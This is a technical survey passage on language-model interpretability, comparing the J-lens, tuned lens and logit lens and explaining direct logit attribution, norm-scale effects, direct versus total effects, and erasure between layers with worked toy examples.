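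$$\|J_\ell v\|=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady the effect is across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. The averaging therefore favours properties like a document's topic over a word's part of speech, which changes from token to token. It also weakens any direction whose effect depends heavily on context.

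Two modified versions average more selectively. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect, and that using only the strongest 10 to 20 percent of positions made the lens better at finding intermediate concepts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, computes a separate average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these averages with learned weights.

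### Why a trained map skips ahead

A small example shows how the tuned lens and the J-lens can give different readings. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the first for "Mars" and the second for "red", and the final norm leaves the state unchanged. After a middle layer, the state is (1, 0) on prompts about Mars and (0, 0) on all others. A later MLP adds (0, 2) when the first entry exceeds 0.5, so the final state on a Mars prompt is (1, 2) and the model answers "red".

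A tuned lens can match the final output perfectly with a matrix that turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), so it shows "red" before the MLP has produced it. The J-lens instead uses the Jacobian. Moving the first entry slightly away from 0 or 1 doesn't take it across 0.5, so the MLP's output doesn't change and the Jacobian is the identity matrix. The J-lens therefore leaves the state at (1, 0) and shows "Mars".

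Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the same explanation in general terms in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A map fitted to final states captures what usually follows when a hidden state represents basketball, including what later layers compute from it. A derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal increase in that representation, which is too small to trigger the further computation.

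The explanation depends on how the hidden states are distributed. Yan and colleagues prove that if the states are normally distributed, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit to the final states. In the example, a first entry that varied normally around 0.5 would often be close to the threshold, so the average derivative would pick up "red" as well. Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states are far from normal, since a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The tuned lens also minimises a divergence between output distributions rather than a squared error, so the two lenses need not be identical even for normally distributed states.

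### Where the lenses agree and part

The appendices of the Anthropic paper compare the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered by percentage of the model's depth. On the prompt about Mars, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" ranked lower in some layers.

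Gurnee and colleagues systematically tested the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. They counted how often each lens ranked that concept among its top tokens at any layer. The J-lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and almost never found the concept in the association and poetry sets, where the next token at the tested position is a full stop or a line break.

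On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction that either of the other lenses gives for it. Swapping one intermediate concept for another also changed the final answer more often with J-lens directions than with the other lenses' directions, in three models of different sizes.

The order reverses when the lenses are scored by agreement with the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training would suggest. The J-lens was worst, behind even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, since they designed the J-lens to find concepts whether or not the model is about to write them.

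| Share of depth | What the readings have in common |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | No two lenses agree, and none gives meaningful tokens |
| About 38–58% | The J-lens begins to show intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly misses |
| About 62–92% | The logit lens moves towards the J-lens, while the tuned lens continues to show the eventual output |
| Last few layers | All three give the next token |

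Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and almost all of the lens's difference from the logit lens came from the constant vector $b_\ell$. That vector is the same for every input, so the better predictions in those layers reflected which tokens are likely in general. This may not hold for the Pythia models of 2023, but it means that a low prediction error in an early layer isn't enough to show that the lens has decoded anything from the state.

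### The workspace band and the last layers

J-lens readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are informative from about 38 to 92 percent of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues call this range the workspace, by analogy with the global workspace theory of human consciousness, in which information becomes conscious when it is available to many brain processes at once. Within this range, the top token often stays the same from one position to the next, as a topic or plan would. In later layers, the readings switch abruptly to the next token.

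One experiment shows both stages at a single position. The model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers. In the final layers, the top token became "edly", the rest of the word.

It is less clear why the first third of the model gives nothing readable. The early layers may hold no concepts the model could put into words, or they may hold such concepts in a form the lens can't decode. Yan and colleagues provide some support for the second possibility. They found that in Qwen3-8B, the errors from treating the later layers as linear and from states not being normally distributed both grew with the distance between the layer and the target. An average Jacobian should therefore be least reliable in early layers, even if the information is there.

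A test that doesn't use the lens also suggests that something changes at around 38 percent. Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and followed the resulting states through the layers. In early layers, the state moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From layer 38 on, it stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. The boundary is therefore unlikely to be just a product of the lens, but this doesn't establish that the layers before it are empty.

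### The swap test

Each token has a J-lens vector, the corresponding row of $W_UJ_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so one can write practically any state as some combination of these vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that one can build by adding up only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

The limit of 25 is based on how many vectors were active at a typical position. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, caution that this probably overstates the number of separate ideas, because several tokens can name aspects of the same object or scene.

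The swap test was designed to check whether the J-space has a special role in what the model reports. Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If it was about to answer "Soccer", the researchers measured how strongly the state pointed along the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", swapped the two values, and left the rest of the state unchanged. They counted a swap as successful if the new item was then among the model's five most likely outputs. With J-lens vectors, 88 percent of swaps succeeded.

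They then repeated the test with vectors obtained without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the model's state after a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping along the J-space part succeeded in 59 percent of trials, while swapping along the remainder succeeded in 5 percent. The remainder's success rate fell to zero when they also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in every layer.

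By definition, the J-lens finds directions that influence output tokens, so pushing along one of them should make its token more likely. The small share of variance is also less surprising than it looks, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can account for an arbitrarily small or large share. The test's new finding is that most of a concept's vector has very little influence on whether the model names the concept.

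Swaps of unspoken intermediate concepts are harder to explain by the definition alone, because the researchers change one concept and look for a different word in the answer. For questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?", Nanda suggests that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" might share a general "Frenchness", so that swapping "France" would change the answer directly, without a second step of reasoning. But in the middle layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate concept was considerably more effective than swapping the answer, which counts against that explanation.

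Gurnee and colleagues tried a "template lens" for concepts whose names take several tokens. It averages the hidden states that occur just before a chosen word. This lens showed "blackmail" where the J-lens showed only "black", and swapping its Tchaikovsky and Beethoven vectors changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". It also had some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip ahead to the model's final prediction.

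### Two replications with different results

A researcher who independently tried to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 reported failure. This is the same replication in which the sparse variant produced only nine different top tokens. The author wrote a new implementation and confirmed that it reduced to the logit lens when $J=I$. The main test measured how high each lens ranked GPT-2's own top token, taking the median across 60 prompts. The J-lens ranked it higher than the logit lens did at none of the 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at one of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the medians differed by one place. Fitting the matrix on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed almost nothing.

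This measures agreement with the model's next token, and the result matches the Anthropic paper, which had already reported that the J-lens was the worst of the three on that measure. The comparison doesn't test the claim that the J-lens reveals intermediate concepts, because the prompts had no known intermediate concept to look for. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for a correction to improve.

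The same study also scored the lenses on the tokens one to five positions ahead. This measure is closer to the claim because the J-lens averages over present and future positions. The J-lens scored worse again, by 8 to 9 natural-log units in GPT-2 small and by 5 to 7 in GPT-2 medium. But the words that follow in a text aren't the same as the concepts a model is using, and a lens that gives its probability to unwritten concepts will score badly on those words. These results are a good reason not to use the J-lens to predict text. Whether it finds intermediate concepts in models this small remains untested.

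Nanda's review, which Anthropic commissioned, includes a replication that looks directly for intermediate concepts in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda and two collaborators fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens, skipped the first four positions because their state vectors had unusually large norms, and built new versions of the six prompt sets.

| Prompt set | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
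| Multilingual | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word association | Poor scores, which Nanda counts as a success because the data allowed only one correct answer and related words ranked high |
| Multi-step facts | Inconclusive, because swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

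Outside these sets, swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the layers divided less cleanly into bands than in Claude. Nanda concludes that the core claims hold and suggests that the failures may come from experimental error or a less capable model. The multi-step questions may have been too easy, with pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. On this evidence, the J-lens finds intermediate concepts outside Claude, but the support is clear for only two of the six sets.

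According to the review, most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from including effects on later positions. In the paper's tests, versions that considered only the effect on the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it may retrieve "basketball" long before the word could appear, and an average over later positions can detect this.

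### Loudness: where to look for information

Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, put the J-lens to another use in November 2026. A researcher who wants to train a probe has to choose a layer and a token position, and usually does so by trying many. They propose choosing with a score they call loudness. For a set of words $V_s$ related to the information of interest, it is the logarithm of the total probability that the J-lens gives them:

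$$\mathrm{loudness}_s(h_\ell)=\log\sum_{v\in V_s}\mathrm{lens}_J(h_\ell)_v$$

The researchers tested it on two models that reason in text about how to move through a grid. The word set covered directions, and the probes had to predict which of four moves the model would choose if made to answer at that point. On GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes trained on random positions were right 75 percent of the time at the loudest positions, 70 percent at positions chosen with the logit lens, and 66 percent at random positions. Chance was 25 percent. The relation between loudness and accuracy remained after they removed every position at or near a written direction word.

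The J-lens alone predicted the move at close to chance, with 27 percent accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B and 33 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its readings showed that the model was working on a direction, but not which one. The evidence covers one environment and one kind of information. A second word set, about the layout of the grid, was inconclusive because the probes could hardly decode the layout anywhere.

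### One row for every meaning of a word

All of these lenses use the same unembedding row for "bug" whether it means an insect or a software fault, so a high score for the word doesn't distinguish the two. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, divide the score into smaller parts. They train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding, so that the row for token $v$ becomes

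$$w_v=\mu+\sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i+r_v$$

where $\mu$ is the average row, the $d_i$ are directions that many tokens share, the $z_{v,i}$ are weights that are mostly zero, and $r_v$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Multiplying each term by the state that the lens passes to the unembedding splits the token's score into one contribution per direction, plus the average and the remainder.

For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The largest contributions come from directions shared with other words for software defects. He et al. then used eight directions per meaning to identify the intended sense of 20 ambiguous words in new sentences. Their accuracy was about 90 percent, compared with 41 percent when the training labels were shuffled. A classifier that used the full state reached 96 percent,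 so the state contains the intended sense, which the token's name doesn't show.

The method depends on how well the autoencoder reproduces the unembedding's rows, and this varies between models. For one Gemma 4 model, the rebuilt unembedding gave the same top token as the original on only 33 percent of states.

#### The effect of the fitting text

The same paper reports that a J-lens's output can depend on the language of the text used to fit it. He and colleagues fitted separate J-lenses on English and Chinese text and applied both to the same hidden states. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. The logit lens doesn't have this problem because it isn't fitted to any text.

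Across the layers tested in Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token for 64 to 100 percent of prompts. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed for 1 to 10 percent. On Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed for 51 to 80 percent of prompts, and tripling the amount of fitting text hardly reduced the disagreement.

In the Anthropic paper, Gurnee and colleagues found English words in the intermediate layers of a model that was reading Chinese, and took them as evidence that it does its intermediate work in English. But if changing the text used to fit the lens can change the language of the top token while the hidden state stays the same, the token's language isn't enough to establish which language the model works in.

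When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens, the same shared direction still contributed most to both scores in 44 percent of cases on Qwen and about 60 percent on Ministral. This partial overlap suggests that the concept behind a reading is sometimes more stable than the token that names it. A researcher who relies on the exact word in a J-lens reading can check it by refitting the lens on different text and seeing whether the same word appears.

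## Splitting a token's score among attention and MLP layers

The logit lens and its corrected versions decode the whole residual stream at one depth. Direct logit attribution (DLA) uses only the final state, and divides a token's logit among the components whose outputs add up to that state. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, describes DLA as an extension of the logit lens. DLA applies the same final norm and unembedding to each term of the sum separately.

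### Freezing the norm's scale

By the residual sum, the final vector $x$ is the total of the embedding $e$, the attention outputs $a^l$ and the MLP outputs $m^l$. With $s=\mathrm{rms}(x)$ for RMSNorm's divisor and $\gamma$ for its learned scale, the logit of token $w$ is

$$z_w=\frac{x\cdot(\gamma\odot u_w)}{s}$$

The numerator splits term by term, but the divisor depends on all the components together, so DLA holds $s$ at its value from the actual run. The norm is then linear, and *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) notes that any way of writing $x$ as a sum then gives a matching split of the logit. The share of a component with output $c$ is

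$$\mathrm{DLA}_w(c)=\frac{c\cdot(\gamma\odot u_w)}{s}$$

TransformerLens stores the scale during the run and reuses it because one scale applies to the entire stream, according to its documentation page *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*.

In the worked example, the final state is (4, 1), so $s$ is the square root of 8.5, or 2.92. Dividing each component's dot products by $s$ gives the following shares, up to rounding.

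| Component | Output | "Paris" | "Rome" | "the" | "Paris" minus "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.69 |
| Attention | (1, 1) | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| MLP | (3, −1) | 2.06 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 2.74 |
| Sum | (4, 1) | 2.74 | 0.69 | −1.71 | 2.06 |

The bottom row matches the logits that the lens gave after the MLP layer.

### Why the target should be a difference

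The attention layer contributes a quarter of the logit for "Paris", but it adds the same amount to the logit for "Rome", so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The same was true of the first MLP layer in the Louvre example. The embedding adds nothing to the logit for "Paris" but raises the logit for "Rome", which makes "Paris" less likely relative to "Rome".

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a component that adds the same amount to every logit could contribute much of the winning token's logit without influencing the prediction. Taking the difference between two tokens' logits removes this shared amount.

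For an answer $y$ and a rival $r$, the calculation needs only one direction:

$$d=\gamma\odot(u_y-u_r),\qquad \mathrm{DLA}_{y-r}(c)=\frac{c\cdot d}{s}$$

A layer's measured contribution depends on which token the answer is compared with. The final score for "Paris" is 4.46 higher than the score for "the", and the attention layer contributes 1.37 of that difference, but it contributes nothing to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome". The TransformerLens documentation warns that the choice of tokens is "both important and difficult", and recommends also looking at a component's effect on the whole vocabulary.

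One could instead attribute the answer's probability, since the softmax accounts for every competing token. Jantsch and colleagues chose logits for their attribution method partly because the softmax's gradient vanishes when the model gives one token a probability close to 1. They acknowledge that stopping at the logits makes their method miss components that suppress an answer.

### Heads, source positions, neurons and features

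An attention layer's output is a sum over heads and source positions, so its share splits the same way. Let $o_j^{l,h}$ be the vector that head $h$ would add if it attended only to position $j$, and $\alpha_j^{l,h}$ its actual attention weight. Leaving out biases, the layer's share is

$$\frac{a^l\cdot d}{s}=\sum_h\sum_j \alpha_j^{l,h}\,\frac{o_j^{l,h}\cdot d}{s}$$

A layer's total can be zero because its heads' contributions cancel. If the toy's attention layer had two heads, one adding (1.5, 0) and the other adding (−0.5, 1), their shares in the difference would be +1.03 and −1.03.

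Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use the split by position to find heads that favour the wrong instruction. In a typical case, the system prompt asks for an answer in English and the user asks for one in French. For each head, they take its contribution to the logit of the first token the model would produce, and add up the shares from the system instruction's positions and the user instruction's positions separately. Where the user's total is larger, they strengthen the vectors that the head takes from the system instruction and weaken those it takes from the user's. On one set of conflicting prompts, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction from 6.8 to 83.5 percent. Adjusting these heads can evidently change the answer, but that doesn't confirm the size of any one head's share.

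The MLP's share can be split by neuron. Neuron $u$ adds its activation $n_u$ times its output vector $w_u$, so its share is $n_u\,(w_u\cdot d)/s$. Suppose the toy's MLP output of (3, −1) came from one neuron adding (3, 1) and another adding (0, −2). Each would contribute 1.37 to the difference. The second neuron only lowers the "Rome" logit, so an attribution of the "Paris" logit alone would miss it.

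The same formula works for transcoder features, with the feature's activation in place of the neuron's and its decoder vector in place of the output vector. But a transcoder only approximates the MLP's output. The layer's share is the sum of the features' shares, a term for the transcoder's bias, and a term for its reconstruction error. If the error term is large, the features leave much of the MLP's contribution unexplained.

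### How much the frozen scale leaves out

A component also affects the logits by changing the length of the final vector, and so the divisor. To include that effect, one can subtract the component's output from the final state and apply the norm again:

$$\mathrm{DE}_w(c)=\mathrm{Norm}(x)\cdot u_w-\mathrm{Norm}(x-c)\cdot u_w$$

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) calls this the direct effect and treats DLA as an approximation to it. Subtracting the toy's MLP output leaves (1, 2), which gives "Rome" a lead of 1.26. The MLP's direct effect on the difference is therefore 2.06 + 1.26 = 3.32, compared with a DLA share of 2.74. The direct effect is 0.58 larger because removing the MLP output shortens the state, so the norm divides it by a smaller number and enlarges the lead that "Rome" already had.

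Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average difference was 49 percent of the size of the direct effect. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing each norm's varying divisor with a fixed number, one norm at a time. This reduced the difference to zero, while a control model that kept its norms through similar fine-tuning had a difference of 58 percent, so the whole error comes from the varying divisor.

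The 49 percent error, however, was measured on the logit of the correct token. For any target direction, the error equals the score of everything except $c$, multiplied by the change in $1/s$. If all the logits share a large offset, that offset inflates the error for a single token but cancels in a difference between two logits. That figure is a good reason to distrust single-logit shares in GPT-2, but it doesn't measure the error in a logit difference.

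Some neurons act mainly through the divisor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studies "entropy neurons", whose output vectors lie mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. These neurons lengthen the final vector, which raises the divisor, shrinks the gaps between logits and makes the model less confident. The study ablated neurons with the divisor free to change and again with it held fixed. Fixing the divisor didn't significantly change the effect on the model's loss for randomly chosen neurons, but for some entropy neurons it removed all but a small fraction of the effect.

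Baroni and colleagues found that the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Medium had no effect on the loss once the normalization layers were removed. DLA would give these neurons small shares and miss their influence on the probabilities. This matters less for output routing, because under RMSNorm, changing only the divisor can't change which token ranks first.

### Why a jump in the lens is a different number

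A plot of logit lens readings invites a shortcut, in which the change from one reading to the next serves as the contribution of the layer in between. But the lens divides each partial sum by that sum's own length. Let $x_k$ be the state after step $k$, $s_k$ its root mean square and $c_k$ what the step added. The jump in the logit difference is then

$$\frac{x_k\cdot d}{s_k}-\frac{x_{k-1}\cdot d}{s_{k-1}}=\frac{c_k\cdot d}{s_k}+x_{k-1}\cdot d\left(\frac{1}{s_k}-\frac{1}{s_{k-1}}\right)$$

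The first term on the right comes from the new output, and the second from rescaling everything already in the stream. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, derive the same two terms for a different change, deleting a sentence from the prompt. They note that the rescaling term can be nonzero even when the change has no component along $d$. The toy's attention layer is an example of this.

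| Read after | Lead of "Paris" over "Rome" | Jump | From the new output | From rescaling | DLA share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −2.83 | | | | −0.69 |
| Attention | −1.26 | 1.56 | 0 | 1.56 | 0 |
| MLP | 2.06 | 3.32 | 2.74 | 0.58 | 2.74 |

The norm's rescaling accounts for all of the large shift towards "Paris" that attention appears to cause in the lens. In a deeper model, the new-output term would also differ from the DLA share, because it uses the scale at that depth rather than the final scale.

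The TransformerLens function for reading partial sums can avoid the discrepancy by changing the lens to apply the stored final scale to every sum. The toy example's readings would then be −0.69, −0.69 and 2.06, and each jump would equal the DLA share. Under RMSNorm, this change of scale affects the probabilities but not the rankings, so published lens plots of the same model can show different curves depending on the scale used.

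Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the jump in *READ*, which attributes the decisions of a video classifier that isn't a transformer but has a residual stream and a final norm. They object that the frozen-scale split gives credit to an output that only lengthens the stream, even though this leaves the score unchanged. They instead average the gradient of the score along the path from the state before a block to the state after it, which gives each block exactly its jump.

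They tested the resulting maps by deleting and restoring the regions of the video with the highest attributions. When they ranked regions across space and time together, the average gradient scored 0.390 against 0.373 for the frozen-scale direction on one dataset, and 0.452 against 0.414 on another. The gain is modest, and it comes from a different architecture with other corrections also in place.

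An ordinary gradient at the final state would work less well. Multiplying the whole state by a constant doesn't change the score, so the gradient shares must sum to zero. In the toy example, they are −0.81, −0.61 and 1.41.

A jump measures a change relative to what came before, so it depends on the order in which the components act. The DLA shares would be the same if the three vectors were added in any other order, so they are better for dividing up the final score. The jumps are better for describing how the reading changed with depth.

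### An account of the last sum

With the scale frozen, the split is exact. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied it to models that learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The shares of all the heads, the MLPs and the embedding added up to the model's margin between two labels, with an average error of 0.045 nats (natural-log units) in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. Gao and Gao don't count this as evidence for their explanation of the model. They call the decomposition an accounting identity, which would hold whether or not anyone understood the model.

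The split shows how much each component's output contributes to a token's score, but not what produced that output. In Gao and Gao's models, attention heads at the end of the prompt attend to earlier examples of the same class as the new sentence and copy their labels. When the researchers replaced one example's sentence with a sentence from the other class but kept its label, the margin changed by 2.87 nats, mostly because the heads' attention shifted. A split by source position credits the label tokens that the heads copied, but not the sentences that determined where the heads attended.

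DLA also credits the last component in a chain, such as a head that turns a label into a higher logit after an earlier head has brought that label to the final position. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a head's output points towards the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it, so the head can have a share of zero even when it is essential.

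A component's frozen-scale share can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) compares these shares with a derivative-based measure of what a component transmits to the output. The two measures had opposite signs for one MLP layer in Qwen2.5 and one attention layer in Llama 3.2.

For this reason, researchers usually combine DLA with interventions. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained small two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a string. They used DLA to identify which second-layer component raised the correct token's logit in each task, but they had to patch that component's inputs to learn how the information reached it. In the toy example, too, the attention layer's share of zero doesn't mean the model would still answer "Paris" without that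 layer.

### Choices that change the numbers

Several details of the calculation affect the shares, and papers differ in how they handle them.

Zeng and colleagues leave the final norm out of their formula. Dropping only the divisor multiplies all the shares on one prompt by the same positive number, so the ranking of components stays the same. Averages over prompts will change, however, because each prompt has its own divisor. Dropping the learned scale is more serious because it changes the direction $d$. If the norm in the toy example multiplied the second entry by 5, the attention layer's share in the difference would be −2.74 instead of 0.

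LayerNorm's mean subtraction is linear, so we can apply it to each component's output separately. Baroni and colleagues note that only the division cannot be folded into neighbouring weights. Subtracting the mean turns the toy model's attention output of (1, 1) into (0, 0), so under LayerNorm that layer would contribute nothing to any token's logit.

Subtracting the average token vector from every token's vector, known as centring the unembedding, removes the constant a component adds to all logits. In the toy example, the shares in the "Paris" logit change from 0, 0.69 and 2.06 to −0.11, 0.46 and 1.83, while the logit difference between any two tokens stays the same.

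Part of a token's score comes from biases, which don't belong to any head or neuron. In TransformerLens, an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs plus a bias vector, so the heads' shares of the score alone won't add up to the layer's share. The library's full decomposition collects these bias vectors into a separate term. The total must also include LayerNorm's bias and any bias in the unembedding.

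DLA splits the score of a single token, but an answer often spans several. Chlenski and colleagues score a classification task using "ent" and "contr", the first tokens of "entailment" and "contradiction". The model produces the rest of the word at later positions, each with its own residual vector and its own split. If two answers begin with the same token, their score difference at the first position is zero, so DLA can't separate them there.

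A score is also harder to split when variants of one word have separate tokens. To score "true" against "false", Chlenski and colleagues add up the probabilities of nine variants of each word, with different capitals and prefixes. The logarithm of this sum isn't linear in the final state, so it can't be split exactly among the layers, and they went back to one token per answer for their layer-by-layer analysis.

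Gemma 2 normalises each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the terms to attribute are the normalised vectors. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that when outputs were recorded before that norm, the components did not add up to the stream, with a median relative error of 0.94. Recording them after the norm reduced the error to less than one part in ten million. This mistake is easy to make because Gemma's name for the norm on the attention output is the name Llama and Qwen use for the norm on the MLP's input.

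If a layer has a norm on its output, splitting the layer by head or neuron also requires freezing that norm's divisor, because the norm acts on the sum of the head or neuron outputs. The chess network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* is post-norm, so an exact split would have to freeze the divisor of every later norm.

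## Why a direct contribution is not the whole cause

A layer can change the model's answer without contributing to it directly, by changing what a later layer writes. In the worked example, the attention layer contributed nothing directly to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome". But suppose the MLP layer produces its output, (3, −1), only because of what the attention layer wrote. Removing the attention layer then removes that output too, which leaves only the embedding, (0, 1). The lead of "Paris" falls from +2.06 to −2.83, so "Rome" now ranks above "Paris".

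### Direct and total effects

A component's total effect is the change in the output when a researcher replaces what the component writes and lets every later layer recompute. Its direct effect is the change from the same replacement when all other components keep their outputs from the original run. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) take both definitions from causal inference in *The Hydra Effect*. They show that a component's frozen-scale share equals the direct effect of replacing its output with zero. If the replacement comes from another prompt, the direct effect is the component's share minus the replacement's share.

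| Change to the toy model | Final state | Lead of "Paris" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1) | 2.06 | |
| Attention output leaves the final sum, scale frozen | (3, 0) | 2.06 | 0 |
| The same, with the norm recomputed | (3, 0) | 2.83 | −0.77 |
| Attention removed, so the MLP adds nothing | (0, 1) | −2.83 | 4.89 |

The MLP's missing contribution accounts for 2.74 of the total loss of 4.89. The other 2.1 or so arises because the norm scales up the short vector that remains, which also increases the lead of "Rome". Baroni and colleagues count recomputing the norm as part of the direct effect and McGrath and colleagues do not, which is why the two middle rows of the table differ.

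*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures a component's direct effect by patching. It runs the model on an altered prompt, subtracts the component's output from the residual stream just before the final norm, and adds the component's output from the original prompt. Because this change bypasses the later layers, subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect, which passes through them.

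Components at earlier token positions have no direct effect on the next token, however important they are, because they act only through attention.

McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. This is unexpected, because ablating a component removes its own contribution and may also break whatever depends on it. They describe two simple arrangements that would produce this result. Suppose a component writes $x$ and a later one writes $f$, so that the output is $x+f$. If $f$ is always $-x$, the output is zero whether or not the first component works. If instead $f$ is zero while the first component works and equals that component's usual value when it fails, the output stays at that value. In both arrangements, ablating the first component does not change the output, although its direct effect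 is $x$.

### Erasure

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of cancellation in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. To follow a component's output $b$ through the stream, they computed how much of it the state $a$ still contained at each depth:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

The ratio is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when nothing is left along its direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. The third layer's attention then reduced it almost to 0. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7 percent of the first-layer head's output.

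The researchers then subtracted the early head's output from the values that the six heads read, and changed nothing else. This raised the ratio after the third attention layer from 0.12 in the normal run to 0.91. Most of the erasure was therefore a response to the early head's output, rather than the result of the six heads happening to write in an opposing direction.

DLA credits the early head for a vector that is mostly gone by the end, and gives the erasing heads credit of the opposite sign. Janiak and colleagues compared these credits using the logit difference between the model's top two tokens, counting only the part of the erasing heads' output that came from reading the early head. The credits had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of the early head's credit. Someone who looked only at the largest credits could conclude that one head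 promotes the answer and six suppress it, when the first head is mainly writing a vector that the other six erase.

The researchers also built four prompts to exploit the problem. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", with "top" second, and the early head has a high DLA score for favouring "bottom". When the researchers fed that head unrelated text, its score barely changed across 300 trials, while the same replacement greatly changed the scores of the other top-ranked heads on these prompts. The early head writes much the same vector whatever the text, and that vector happens to point towards "bottom". This could still make "bottom" slightly more likely, but it can't explain how the model works out the answer from the prompt.

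#### Erasure in larger models

That result concerns one head in a very small model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of open models for opposition between neighbouring layers. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 over roughly 100,000 tokens. The pattern did not appear between layers further apart. It was also absent in GPT-2 and the Phi models, so tests on GPT-2 may understate how common erasure is in other models.

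To test whether one layer was responding to the other, Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output up or down in the input to the next layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Scaling it up strengthened the next layer's opposition almost in proportion, and scaling it down weakened that opposition. MLP layers seem to make most of the corrections. Their outputs oppose both the preceding attention output and the preceding MLP output, while the outputs of different attention layers tend to agree.

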